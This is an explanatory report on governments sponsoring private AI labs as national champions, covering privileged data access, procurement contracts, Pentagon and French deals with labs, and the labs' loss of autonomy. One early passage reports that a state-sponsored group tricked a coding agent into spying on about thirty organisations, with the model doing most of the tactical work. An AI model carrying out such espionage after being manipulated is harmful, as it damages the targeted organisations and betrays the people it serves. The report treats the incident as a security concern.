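# State Sponsorship of a Private AI Lab as a National Champion: Benefits, Loss of Autonomy and Government Interference

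## What it means for a state to sponsor an AI lab

A national champion is a company, usually a private one, that a government favours over its rivals because it wants a strong domestic firm in that industry. In 1968, for example, the British government used research subsidies to merge several computer makers into one company, ICL. South Korea subsidised the Hyundai conglomerate, and at times shielded it from foreign competition, as it moved into one industry after another. Both cases appear in the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009). In AI, the candidates are frontier developers, usually called labs, which train models at or near the best capability of the day.

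State sponsorship is the data, contracts, money, computing power or protection that a government gives to one company or a few but not to the rest. Some writers use "champion" more loosely. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, includes companies that merely benefit from a general wish to see them grow. That definition is too broad for studying what a lab gives up in return for help, because a government that has given a company no special support can threaten it only with the powers it holds over every company.

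### Why governments want a lab of their own

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 says that national champions at the frontier of AI may become "a critical pillar of our national and economic security" by the end of the decade. It says state help is needed because the current leaders are so far ahead that private investors alone will not fund a new challenger, especially in the next two or three years. Its models for a more active state are Japan's trade ministry, MITI, and Singapore's Economic Development Board, both as they worked in the 1960s.

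The security argument has become more concrete since then. In November 2025 the American lab Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had tricked its coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from such evidence that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. That is an argument for reliable access, which a country could in principle get from a foreign supplier.

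The British plan put the economic gain from AI adoption at up to £400 billion by 2030, but British firms can adopt American models. A domestic lab adds a share of the profits and some say in how the technology develops. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, warned in October 2026 that without urgent action the country could end up as a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). A background note in the OECD collection found no evidence that foreign-owned companies bring fewer benefits than domestic ones. That finding predates modern AI, though, and a lab that serves a country from data centres abroad probably brings it fewer benefits than a foreign car plant does.

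Of the reasons for sponsoring a lab, fear of dependence gained the most force in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, came back on 1 July. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how European politicians reacted at once. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Many politicians elsewhere in Europe called for faster development of European models.

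IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, instead presents the order as more like a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool than a cutoff aimed at Europe. The models also became unavailable inside the United States. But the motive makes little difference to a government planning its hospitals or cyber defence, and the commentary treats the dependence as real. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the position with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for Galileo and China for BeiDou.

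Most states that sponsor a lab can realistically expect one some way behind the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. More than 60 governments have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have put money into computing power of their own, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). In an interview with Nolan, Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race.

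### How sponsorship differs from other ties to the state

Two questions distinguish sponsorship from the other ways governments deal with technology companies: who owns the company, and could a rival have had the same treatment on the same terms?

An ordinary contractor sells the state a product that competitors were free to offer. Amazon's cloud division, for example, rents computing capacity to public agencies as it does to private firms. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) call this approach "outsourced provision" and note that it is quick but can leave the government dependent on a few suppliers.

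A regulated company obeys rules that bind its whole industry. For example, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes sellers of AI software liable for harm without proof of fault. It applies equally to French labs and to American labs with European customers. Such rules may cost a lab a lot of money without singling it out.

In a state-owned company, the government is the owner. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a government company in 1969 and privatised it in 1994. Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, a current AI venture, with backing from its sovereign wealth fund, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

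A government-run lab works on the state's own programme. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States is managed by a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell under contract to the Department of Energy, according to the acknowledgements in *AI Sovereignty* (2026). It still counts as government-run here because its work is the government's.

A national champion falls between a contractor and a state-owned company. It has private owners and usually private customers, but it also gets something from the government that its rivals do not. A contractor can become a champion without any announcement if officials stop seriously considering other bids. Sitaraman and Parek found that one country often uses different approaches for chips, data centres and models, so a single label for a whole country's policy is usually wrong.

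### What a sponsor can give

- Data: privileged access means permission to use government-held data, such as health records, that competitors cannot use on the same terms.
- Contracts: the state can act as an anchor customer, a buyer whose early, large or long-term orders make a supplier's investment worthwhile.
- Money and compute: compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and a sponsor can supply it directly or pay for it. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in and support domestic AI companies, the UK government reported a year after its plan.
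- Protection from rivals or rules: a government can steer buyers away from foreign products, block a foreign takeover or soften a regulation.

Protection is the least familiar of these forms of sponsorship, partly because it need not appear in any budget. India's government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to put domestic models first and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026). Looser regulation can also protect companies. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a critical collection of essays on industrial policy, Max von Thun argues that the wish for European champions led some policymakers to undermine safeguards in the EU's AI Act. Weaker safeguards help every company they cover, so they count as sponsorship only to the extent that officials shaped them for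 particular firms.

### Autonomy, and how a private lab can lose it

Autonomy is a lab's power to decide for itself what research it does, whom it employs, which customers it serves and for what uses, and who owns it. Interference is the use of state power to change one of those decisions other than through a general rule or an ordinary buyer's choice. Suppose a lab forbids the use of its model in weapons. An army that buys a different model as a result is making an ordinary buyer's choice, but one that threatens the lab's other business to get the ban lifted is interfering.

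A lab can lose control of some of these decisions without any change in its legal status. Its shareholders still own it and appoint its directors, but it also needs chips, electricity, building permits, export licences and paying customers. A government that controls any of these can bargain over choices that legally belong to the company. Governments did this long before AI. The OECD's background note describes states that used their influence over credit, procurement and taxes to push a company into a merger, a decision about ownership, even though they held no shares in it.

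The order of June 2026 shows that a company can lose some of its autonomy while remaining privately owned. For almost three weeks, a Commerce Department licence requirement restricted users' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The department imposed the requirement on this one company without publishing criteria. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees until a second letter on 26 June exempted them for Mythos.

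Washington did not need to be Anthropic's sponsor to do this, since it acted under export law. Sponsorship gives the state more ways to influence the lab, and the state expects something in return. Under the British plan, the state would provide investment, sites for data centres, data and help with recruitment, and should get "economic upside from, and influence on, governance of frontier AI" in exchange. In India the return may be shares. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that the government could take a small stake in the lab Sarvam AI after supporting it with public resources. A gradual growth of government control over private labs without a change of owner is usually called soft nationalization.

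### Three hard cases

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab in Hangzhou, has a private founder and a growing number of state investors. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund billionaire, controlled nearly the whole company and refused outside money for years (Lazarus, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, 2026). State investors then supplied about 2 per cent of its first funding round and about 27 per cent of the second, in October 2026 (杨, *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, 2026). Those are shares of the money raised, not of the company. Of the outside investors in both rounds, only the national AI fund got votes (郭, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, 2026).

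So Liang appears to keep the decision over ownership, but DeepSeek is still a national champion because the Chinese government backs it. The list of shareholders is a poor guide to who controls the other three decisions, since Beijing can also influence a lab through model registration, data rules, the allocation of compute and informal guidance. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, calls this "state steering" and argues that China has little need to seize its labs because it has so many other tools.

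Mistral, in Paris, raises the opposite difficulty. French officials devoted much of the AI summit they hosted in February 2025 to promoting the company and attracting capital, and President Macron courted investors by promising simpler EU rules, as Frazier describes. The French state is also a customer. Mistral has sold shares to foreign investors, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, but it still qualifies as a champion because the definition depends on whom a government favours, not on the shareholders' nationality. It would be a harder case if a foreign company tried to buy control. Britain let Google acquire the London lab DeepMind, and Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government's AI safety taskforce, has asked whether the country should buy it back.

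The large American labs fit the term "national champion" least well. Washington deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at the same time, and private customers supply most of their revenue. None of them is strictly a national champion, because the government has not chosen one over the others. "State sponsorship" can still apply, because it covers selective support for a few companies as well as for one. A particular lab's status could change quickly. Kalash notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. If Washington then began to favour OpenAI over its competitors, the company would become a national champion.

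Because they have private revenue, these labs can refuse a government contract more easily than a lab whose main customer is the government. Private revenue gives them less independence in other areas, because they still want the government's help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. Officials can also do without any one lab more easily when they have several to choose from.

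## Privileged access to government data

Private money can replace much of what a sponsor gives a lab, but some government data has no commercial substitute. People give the state information because the law requires it or because they need a public service, and some agencies have kept records for decades. The data of most interest to AI developers falls into four groups:

- Health: a national health service holds diagnoses, scans and prescriptions that follow patients for much of their lives. A lab can buy records from private hospitals, but these rarely cover a whole population.
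- Security: police and border agencies hold street video and identity photographs on a scale that no company could lawfully match.
- Science: government laboratories hold results from experiments that companies could not afford or would not be allowed to repeat, such as nuclear tests.
- Administration: tax returns, benefit claims and court files. Companies can buy rough equivalents of some of these, such as credit histories, but only the state can make everyone report.

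A lab may get government data through a service contract, a licence or a secure research environment. Under a service contract, the lab processes records for an agency, for example by searching police video, and often has no right to use them for anything else. A licence lets it use the data in its own products, perhaps for a fee. In a secure research environment, the records stay on computers that the government controls. The lab's staff log in, run their analysis and take out only results that an official has checked.

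However a lab gets access to government data, it needs to know whether it may keep a model trained on that data. If it can't keep the model, it gains experience but little that it can sell.

### How state data can help a commercial product

The best evidence that access helps a company comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman. The three economists start with a simple model of a firm that writes software for both the state and private customers:

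q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

Here q_c is the firm's output of commercial software and q_g its output of government software. Government data, d_g, and private data, d_p, appear in both lines because the firm can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both kinds of customer. The same goes for s, which covers other inputs the firm can share, such as tools for managing large datasets. Staff and capital are divided into n_c and n_g because they can't be shared in this way. For example, an engineer can't work on a police system and a shop's system at the same time. X stands for the firm's own characteristics and C for features of the contract other than data, such as political connections.

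The effect of extra government data on commercial output then has four parts:

Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

The first term is the direct benefit of the data. The second is negative if the firm uses government data instead of gathering private data. The third is positive if the firm gets better at handling data in general, and the fourth is negative if government work takes staff away from commercial products. The total can be positive or negative.

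A hypothetical firm has ten engineers, each of whom finishes one commercial product a year. It wins a police contract that occupies three of them. If the police data makes the other seven 60 per cent more productive, the firm's commercial output rises from ten products a year to 7 × 1.6 = 11.2, but if the gain is only 20 per cent, output falls to 7 × 1.2 = 8.4. The firm needs a gain of about 43 per cent to match its original output. The contract also brings in revenue, which might pay for more engineers. A firm that already has plenty of similar data is more likely to see the smaller gain.

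### Facial recognition firms in China

Beraja and colleagues tested the idea on Chinese facial recognition firms. The algorithms need footage of huge numbers of faces from many angles, which Chinese police collect. A 2018 contract from Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

The economists identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 public security contracts involving at least one of the firms. Most of the firms had never won a government contract of any kind. The main comparison covers 919 firms whose first contract came from a security agency.

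They could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of surveillance cameras per resident in the police agency's prefecture, an administrative area below the province. A contract counted as data-rich if the prefecture was above the median when the agency awarded it, and as data-scarce otherwise. Of the 919 firms, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

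The economists used a triple-difference design, which combines changes over time, differences in whether and when firms won a contract, and differences in how much data the contract offered. Comparing data-rich with data-scarce police contracts isolates the effect of the data, because any benefit that all police contracts bring, such as prestige, should cancel out. The economists also controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes over time that affected the whole industry.

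The study measured output by counting the software that firms had registered with the government, and used a trained neural network to sort it by intended customer. The network agreed with human labels for customer type about 72 per cent of the time, so the measure is fairly noisy.

Firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.0 more commercial products than the others after one year and about 1.9 more after three years. The three-year gain was 20.2 per cent of their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, so the extra state work did not crowd out commercial work overall.

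The estimated three-year gap in commercial output between firms with data-rich and data-scarce contracts has a standard error of 0.55, so it likely lies between roughly 0.8 and 2.9 products. The gap grew unevenly, and at eighteen months it was only 0.5 products and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over three years, so richer data accounts for only a modest part of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

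The economists then tested other explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Better firms won the data-rich contracts | Looked for differences in output before the contract, then controlled for age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software |
| Data-rich contracts paid more, or came from richer places | Controlled for contract value and local income per head |
| The contracts called for different work | Controlled for differences in the wording of contracts |
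| Winning the contract advertised the firm's quality | Looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary |
| Political connections helped the firm | Left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, then left out contracts from a firm's home province |
| Firms only learned to manage data better | Controlled for the data-management software they had written before the contract |

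The result held up in every test. Firms wrote more data-management software after a data-rich contract, but controlling for their earlier work in that area barely changed the estimate. These tests make it unlikely that money or favouritism explains the whole effect. They do less to rule out factors that tend to accompany cameras, such as an unusually ambitious local police force that pushes its suppliers harder. The economists say they cannot directly control for unobserved differences between firms that change over time.

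### Could the firms keep what they learned?

A more basic doubt is whether the firms were allowed to reuse police data at all. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, read some of the contracts and found strict limits. Under its contract with the Shanghai railway police, the facial recognition company Yitu had to hand over the custom system's source code without keeping a copy, return all the data and delete it from its own computers. Huawei's contract to provide cloud services to the Sichuan provincial government had similar terms, and Huawei would owe 30 per cent of the contract's value if it failed to return or destroy information at the end of the project.

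Cheng and Lim offer another explanation for why firms develop new technology after such contracts. Government agencies ask for customised products, which forces firms to develop new methods, and government money pays for the work. Cheng and Lim also argue that firms often have reasons to prefer other data, including public datasets, their own records and computer-generated synthetic data. An engineer at one of China's officially designated AI champions told them that companies would rather find data elsewhere than risk breaking the law.

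Two contracts cannot show what happened under all 28,023 contracts, and Cheng and Lim accept that undisclosed data sharing may take place. Their explanation also fits government products better than commercial ones, since it is not obvious why customising a system for police in a city with many cameras should lead to more software for shops.

Beraja and colleagues argue that a firm barred from reusing data might still reuse the algorithm trained on it. Yitu's terms still fit this argument poorly, because the firm had to hand over the code as well. But its engineers would have kept what they learned from working with that much video, whatever the contract said. Working with state data probably helped these firms commercially, but nobody has directly observed how.

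### General-purpose language models

The result probably carries over only weakly to general-purpose language models. The Chinese police had a near-monopoly on street video, whereas a language model learns mostly from web pages, books, computer code and synthetic text, which labs can get without a government's help. Cheng and Lim point out that DeepSeek's technical papers describe training on public web data and public datasets. In the economists' model, this means d_p is already very large, so extra government data adds less.

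The study's measure of success, the number of software releases up to 2019, is also a poor match for a frontier developer. A lab that sells access to a few very large models cares more about their quality than about how many products it registers. For example, a single government dataset might improve a model's answers about tax law without making it noticeably better at programming.

Training on government data also creates a confidentiality problem, because language models can repeat passages from their training data. A lab that trained a public chatbot on patient records would risk exposing them. It would have to remove identifying details, limit who could use the model, or keep a separate model for the agency that owns the data. Each of these precautions reduces the commercial value of access to the data.

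Government data is likely to be much more useful for specialised models. Scans linked to patients' later health could help train a diagnostic system, and decades of experimental results could help train a model that designs materials. Beraja and colleagues suggest that their mechanism may apply to health and satellite data, but they did not test this. A lab could also use such data to test its models, for instance by comparing a model's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients.

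### The value of the data and the value of exclusivity

A lab with privileged access to government data benefits both from using the data and from its rivals being unable to use it. Suppose a lab uses hospital scans to build a diagnostic product that would earn £10 million a year if three competitors had the same scans and £50 million if nobody else did. Access to the data is worth £10 million a year to the lab, and exclusivity is worth the other £40 million. Much of that £40 million comes from higher prices or at competitors' expense, so the country benefits less from exclusivity than the lab does.

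A government can give the same scans to four labs, and each can train on all of them, because using data does not deplete it. Beraja and colleagues cite research by Abhishek Nagaraj which found that public maps from Landsat, the American government's satellite programme, led to more gold discoveries and encouraged new companies to enter the industry. They also warn that giving data only to certain firms could discourage entry and slow the growth of the whole sector.

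There is a reasonable case for giving a lab some exclusive access. Old records are often messy, and a lab may refuse to pay for cleaning them if its competitors can use the result for free. But the state could pay for the cleaning itself, or give the lab a head start of a year or two. A permanent exclusive right is hard to justify on these grounds, though it would add the most to a national champion's profits.

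### What governments have offered

The largest current offer of government data is the Genesis Mission, an American programme that President Trump created on 24 November 2025. It is meant to combine federal supercomputers, AI models and scientific data in one platform. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House order that created the programme, says the government holds the world's largest collection of scientific datasets.

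The order gave no company an automatic right to that data. It required the energy secretary to write standard agreements on data use and model sharing, set rules for who owns the resulting inventions, and vet outside partners. The Department of Energy says it will open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". This is not privileged access if every competent lab can qualify on the same terms, but it could become so if officials used the vetting to let in some labs and keep out their rivals.

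A year later, the government had delivered a good deal of research and computing. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer called Lux. Work on the data was further behind. In an interview for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, said that making datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" and that a lack of money was limiting the programme. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

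So far, the best-documented support has gone from the companies to the state. In October 2026, eleven technology companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The companies may hope that government scientists will come to rely on their products, or that contributing will get them better access to data. No public evidence so far establishes that any frontier developer has an exclusive right to train on federal scientific data.

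American purchasing rules make it harder for a lab to get the right to train on government data through an ordinary contract. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, federal policy directs agencies to stop suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data unless the agency expressly agrees. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a stricter clause. The draft banned suppliers from using government data to improve a model for any other customer or for any commercial purpose (Holland & Knight, 2026). Under the draft, the government would also own any model a supplier customised by fine-tuning it on government data, according to the JD Supra analysis.

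A revised draft kept the ban on training, according to PubKGroup, which covers government contracting. The agency then set final wording to take effect on 19 October, with changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The drafts are therefore better evidence of what officials wanted than of the terms that now apply. Even under the strictest version, a government could still share data through a separate research agreement.

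British plans also lean towards shared access. The action plan of January 2025 called for a National Data Library and for the government to identify at least five valuable public datasets that it could open to researchers and companies. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, promised up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, a single point through which approved researchers could apply to use NHS data. Neither is known to have given one frontier developer exclusive use of public records. But the action plan would also have the state give data to its chosen AI companies, which could become privileged access if their competitors had to wait longer or accept worse terms.

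### The Royal Free and DeepMind

An earlier British agreement shows why health data is risky for a sponsor to offer. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind, by then owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerted doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The app used a standard NHS formula, and DeepMind did not train AI on the records.

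The hospital argued that it was sharing the records for patients' direct care, for which doctors can normally assume consent. But it had used them to test the app before any doctor relied on it. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the law. It had not properly told patients what it was doing, and the regulator was not persuaded that a test needed 1.6 million records. The hospital was held responsible because it was legally in charge of the data. The regulator imposed no fine and let the hospital keep using Streams after it promised changes.

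DeepMind admitted it had underestimated the rules around patient data. It had also promised that the records would never be linked to Google's products or accounts. When it announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would move to Google, critics accused it of breaking that promise, although the company said the hospitals still controlled the data. A patient later sued on behalf of everyone whose records the hospital had shared. The courts dismissed the case, most recently in December 2024, because the claimants could not show that each of them had suffered enough harm to sue.

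The legal risk to a lab would probably have been greater if it had trained a model on the records. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with photos from users it had misled. A lab that builds a product on unlawfully shared government data could lose the product as well as the data, even if the government made the mistake.

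## The government as a major customer

Few labs have received privileged data from a government, but most of the leading American ones have sold to the government. A contract won in open competition can give a lab several things that a private sale usually does not, although it is not sponsorship.

### What a contract brings besides revenue

A lab has to order chips and hire staff long before it knows how many people will pay for its next model. A government that promises to buy a set amount for three years removes some of the risk, and lenders may treat the promise as evidence that the lab can repay them. Only committed spending has this effect, and many government contracts commit the agency to spend just a small part of the contract's maximum value, called the ceiling.

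Security accreditation is the official approval that a product needs before an agency may use it with sensitive information. American civilian agencies rely on a programme called FedRAMP, whose High level covers their most sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon grades its networks by "Impact Level". Level 6 handles secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Approval takes time and money, but it makes the next government sale easier and keeps out competitors that lack it. Joining an official list of suppliers has a similar effect. Fortune (2025) reported that when Elon Musk's lab xAI won a defence contract in July 2025, it also joined the General Services Administration's list, which let every federal agency buy its products.

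A government customer is also a good reference for a company when selling to others. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), which announced a discount for public bodies, listed results from earlier users. Georgia's Department of Revenue, for example, had cut the time to digitise a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes. Few young companies can cite a tax authority as a satisfied customer, although these figures come from OpenAI, which was selling the product.

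The fourth benefit is feedback from demanding users. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, obtained through a lawsuit. The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI allow the Pentagon to give the labs test datasets based on military tasks, and briefings on missions and threats. A later amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. An engineer who watches an analyst struggle with a model can learn how to improve it, even if the lab is not allowed to train on the analyst's data.

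Under the same agreements, the labs also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on what future models may do, which gives them a chance to influence what it buys next. They forecast the risks of their own products as well. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

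### Anchor customers and large customers

A large customer is an anchor customer only if its orders change what the supplier decides to build.

Suppose it would cost a lab $60 million to build and run a version of its model for a secret military network, and no private company would buy that version. If the defence ministry commits to paying $30 million a year for three years, the lab earns $90 million and the project is worthwhile. The ministry is the anchor customer for that version because its commitment justifies building it. If the ministry spent the same $30 million a year on ordinary subscriptions, it would be a large customer but not an anchor customer.

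A government can therefore be the anchor customer for one product but not for the whole lab. The Pentagon is probably in this position with the largest American labs. Nobody else needs a model that runs on its classified networks, but private customers would have paid for the underlying model anyway.

### American defence contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for office work and for combat. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. CDAO (2025), the office's announcement of the July awards, said they would widen the military's use of AI and help the companies understand national security needs. The four ceilings total $800 million, but Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed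 out that the Pentagon would spend that much only if it took up every option.

The documented commitments are about 1 per cent of the ceilings. The Pentagon initially obligated, or legally committed, just under $2 million to OpenAI. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, still listed only $1,999,999 for the agreement, although its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Anthropic's two-year agreement began with $1,999,998, and HigherGov listed no more than that in August 2025. HigherGov also lists a larger but much less publicised OpenAI deal, a one-year agreement for training on an AI platform, to which US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million in October 2025.

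Federal agencies often commit far less money to AI contracts than the contracts allow. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion, about 8 per cent. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent of the potential value, so an American lab that wants large government contracts has to deal mainly with the military.

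The Pentagon next moved the labs' models onto its classified networks. OpenAI signed an amended agreement on 27 February 2026, and Google and xAI reached follow-up deals. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks, but talks on a new agreement broke down over how the Pentagon could use the model. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Some were still settling the details of their contracts. The announcements did not disclose how much the Pentagon would pay, if anything, so the figures in public databases may understate what the labs now earn from it.

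### Near-free offers to civilian agencies

Civilian agencies got the labs' products for almost nothing. According to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1 in August 2025. A purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft shows that the offer lasted until 10 August 2026 and included a version with FedRAMP High authorisation. OpenAI also made a federal offer in 2025. By September 2026 more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under OpenAI's agreements.

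OpenAI's next offer, which runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, charges agencies half the normal price for what they use. It also waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. Licences for a million users would otherwise cost $180 million a year, nearly as much as the ceiling of OpenAI's defence agreement. The offer extends to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the number of eligible workers to about 23 million.

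OpenAI gives agencies a stable discount for 27 months, but the GSA says there are no minimum orders and no spending commitment. The government is therefore not acting as an anchor customer, however many of its employees use ChatGPT. OpenAI probably gains because those employees get used to the product and build their work around it, which would make a later switch to a competitor expensive.

The agency has invited other AI companies to make offers, so the arrangement does not formally favour OpenAI. In practice it suits rich labs, because a small one would struggle to pay for the computing power needed to give its model away to a million people.

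### France and Mistral

Besides promoting Mistral to investors, the French state has become its customer. In March 2025 the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with the company to pursue what the Ministère des Armées called a strategic rapprochement. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition. It lets the armed forces and the ministry's other services use Mistral's models, software and services. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that affiliated public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy's hydrographic service, can also use the agreement.

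The French Ministry of Defense also does joint research with Mistral on robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). On the civilian side, a minister announced a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants. The eventual goal is for all 5.7 million public servants in France to have access to Mistral's chatbot, according to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026).

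Neither the government nor Mistral appears to have published the value of these deals. A framework agreement normally sets the terms for later orders without fixing how much the customer will buy, so the three-year length of this one is weak evidence of steady income for Mistral.

Mistral would like more demand from the public sector. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a company policy paper that Europe needs to "drive demand for homegrown AI". But Mistral's largest known order comes from an American company. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Microsoft therefore looks more like an anchor customer for Mistral's data centres than the French government does.

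### How much revenue comes from the state

A simple measure of a lab's dependence on the state is the share of its yearly revenue that comes from the government. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a full-year estimate based on recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). If the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million ceiling in one year, it would account for 0.4 per cent of that revenue. The roughly $2 million it had obligated by March would be 0.004 per cent.

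The share was higher when the Pentagon made the award, because OpenAI's annualised revenue was then $10 billion and the $200 million ceiling would have been 2 per cent of it. The ceiling has not changed, but if revenue is now $50 billion, as reported, growth in OpenAI's other business has cut the share to a fifth of what it was.

Mistral is much smaller. Sharecast News (2026) reported that its annualised revenue was just over $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. In September its chief financial officer told Reuters that it was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year. The value of its French contracts is not public, so the table applies two hypothetical amounts to both labs.

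| Lab and annualised revenue | Share from $20 million a year | Share from $200 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, June 2025: $10 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 (press report): $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Mistral, February 2026: $400 million | 5% | 50% |
| Mistral, end of 2026 (company forecast): $1 billion | 2% | 20% |

On the forecast for the end of 2026, a French contract worth $4 million a year would make up the same share of Mistral's revenue as the full $200 million would of OpenAI's.

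The civil service plan could eventually matter more than defence. At a hypothetical price of $5 per user per month, 10,000 civil servants would bring Mistral $600,000 a year, but 5.7 million would bring $342 million. If Mistral earned $1 billion from its other customers, the French civil service would then provide about a quarter of its revenue.

### Dependence that revenue does not show

The share of a lab's revenue that comes directly from the government can understate how much the lab depends on the government, partly because some government money arrives through other companies. Claude, for example, first reached the Pentagon's classified networks as part of Maven, a set of tools sold by the contractor Palantir. A lab's accounts may record such sales as private revenue, but the lab would lose them if the government stopped using the contractor's product.

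Accreditation also makes a lab dependent on the government. A lab that loses its approval can lose every public customer that requires it, including agencies that were happy with the product. Private buyers that treat official approval as a sign of good security, such as banks, might also hesitate. A lab that has built a version of its model for classified networks has no buyers for that version outside the government.

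The government's rules for its contractors can affect a lab's revenue more than the government's own purchases do. If officials declare a lab a supply chain risk, companies that sell to the government may have to keep the lab's products out of their government work. Some may stop using them altogether because that is simpler than running two sets of tools. Suppose a lab gets 1 per cent of its revenue from the government and 20 per cent from companies that are also government contractors. If those companies cut their spending on its products by a quarter, the lab loses 5 per cent of its revenue, five times what the government was paying.

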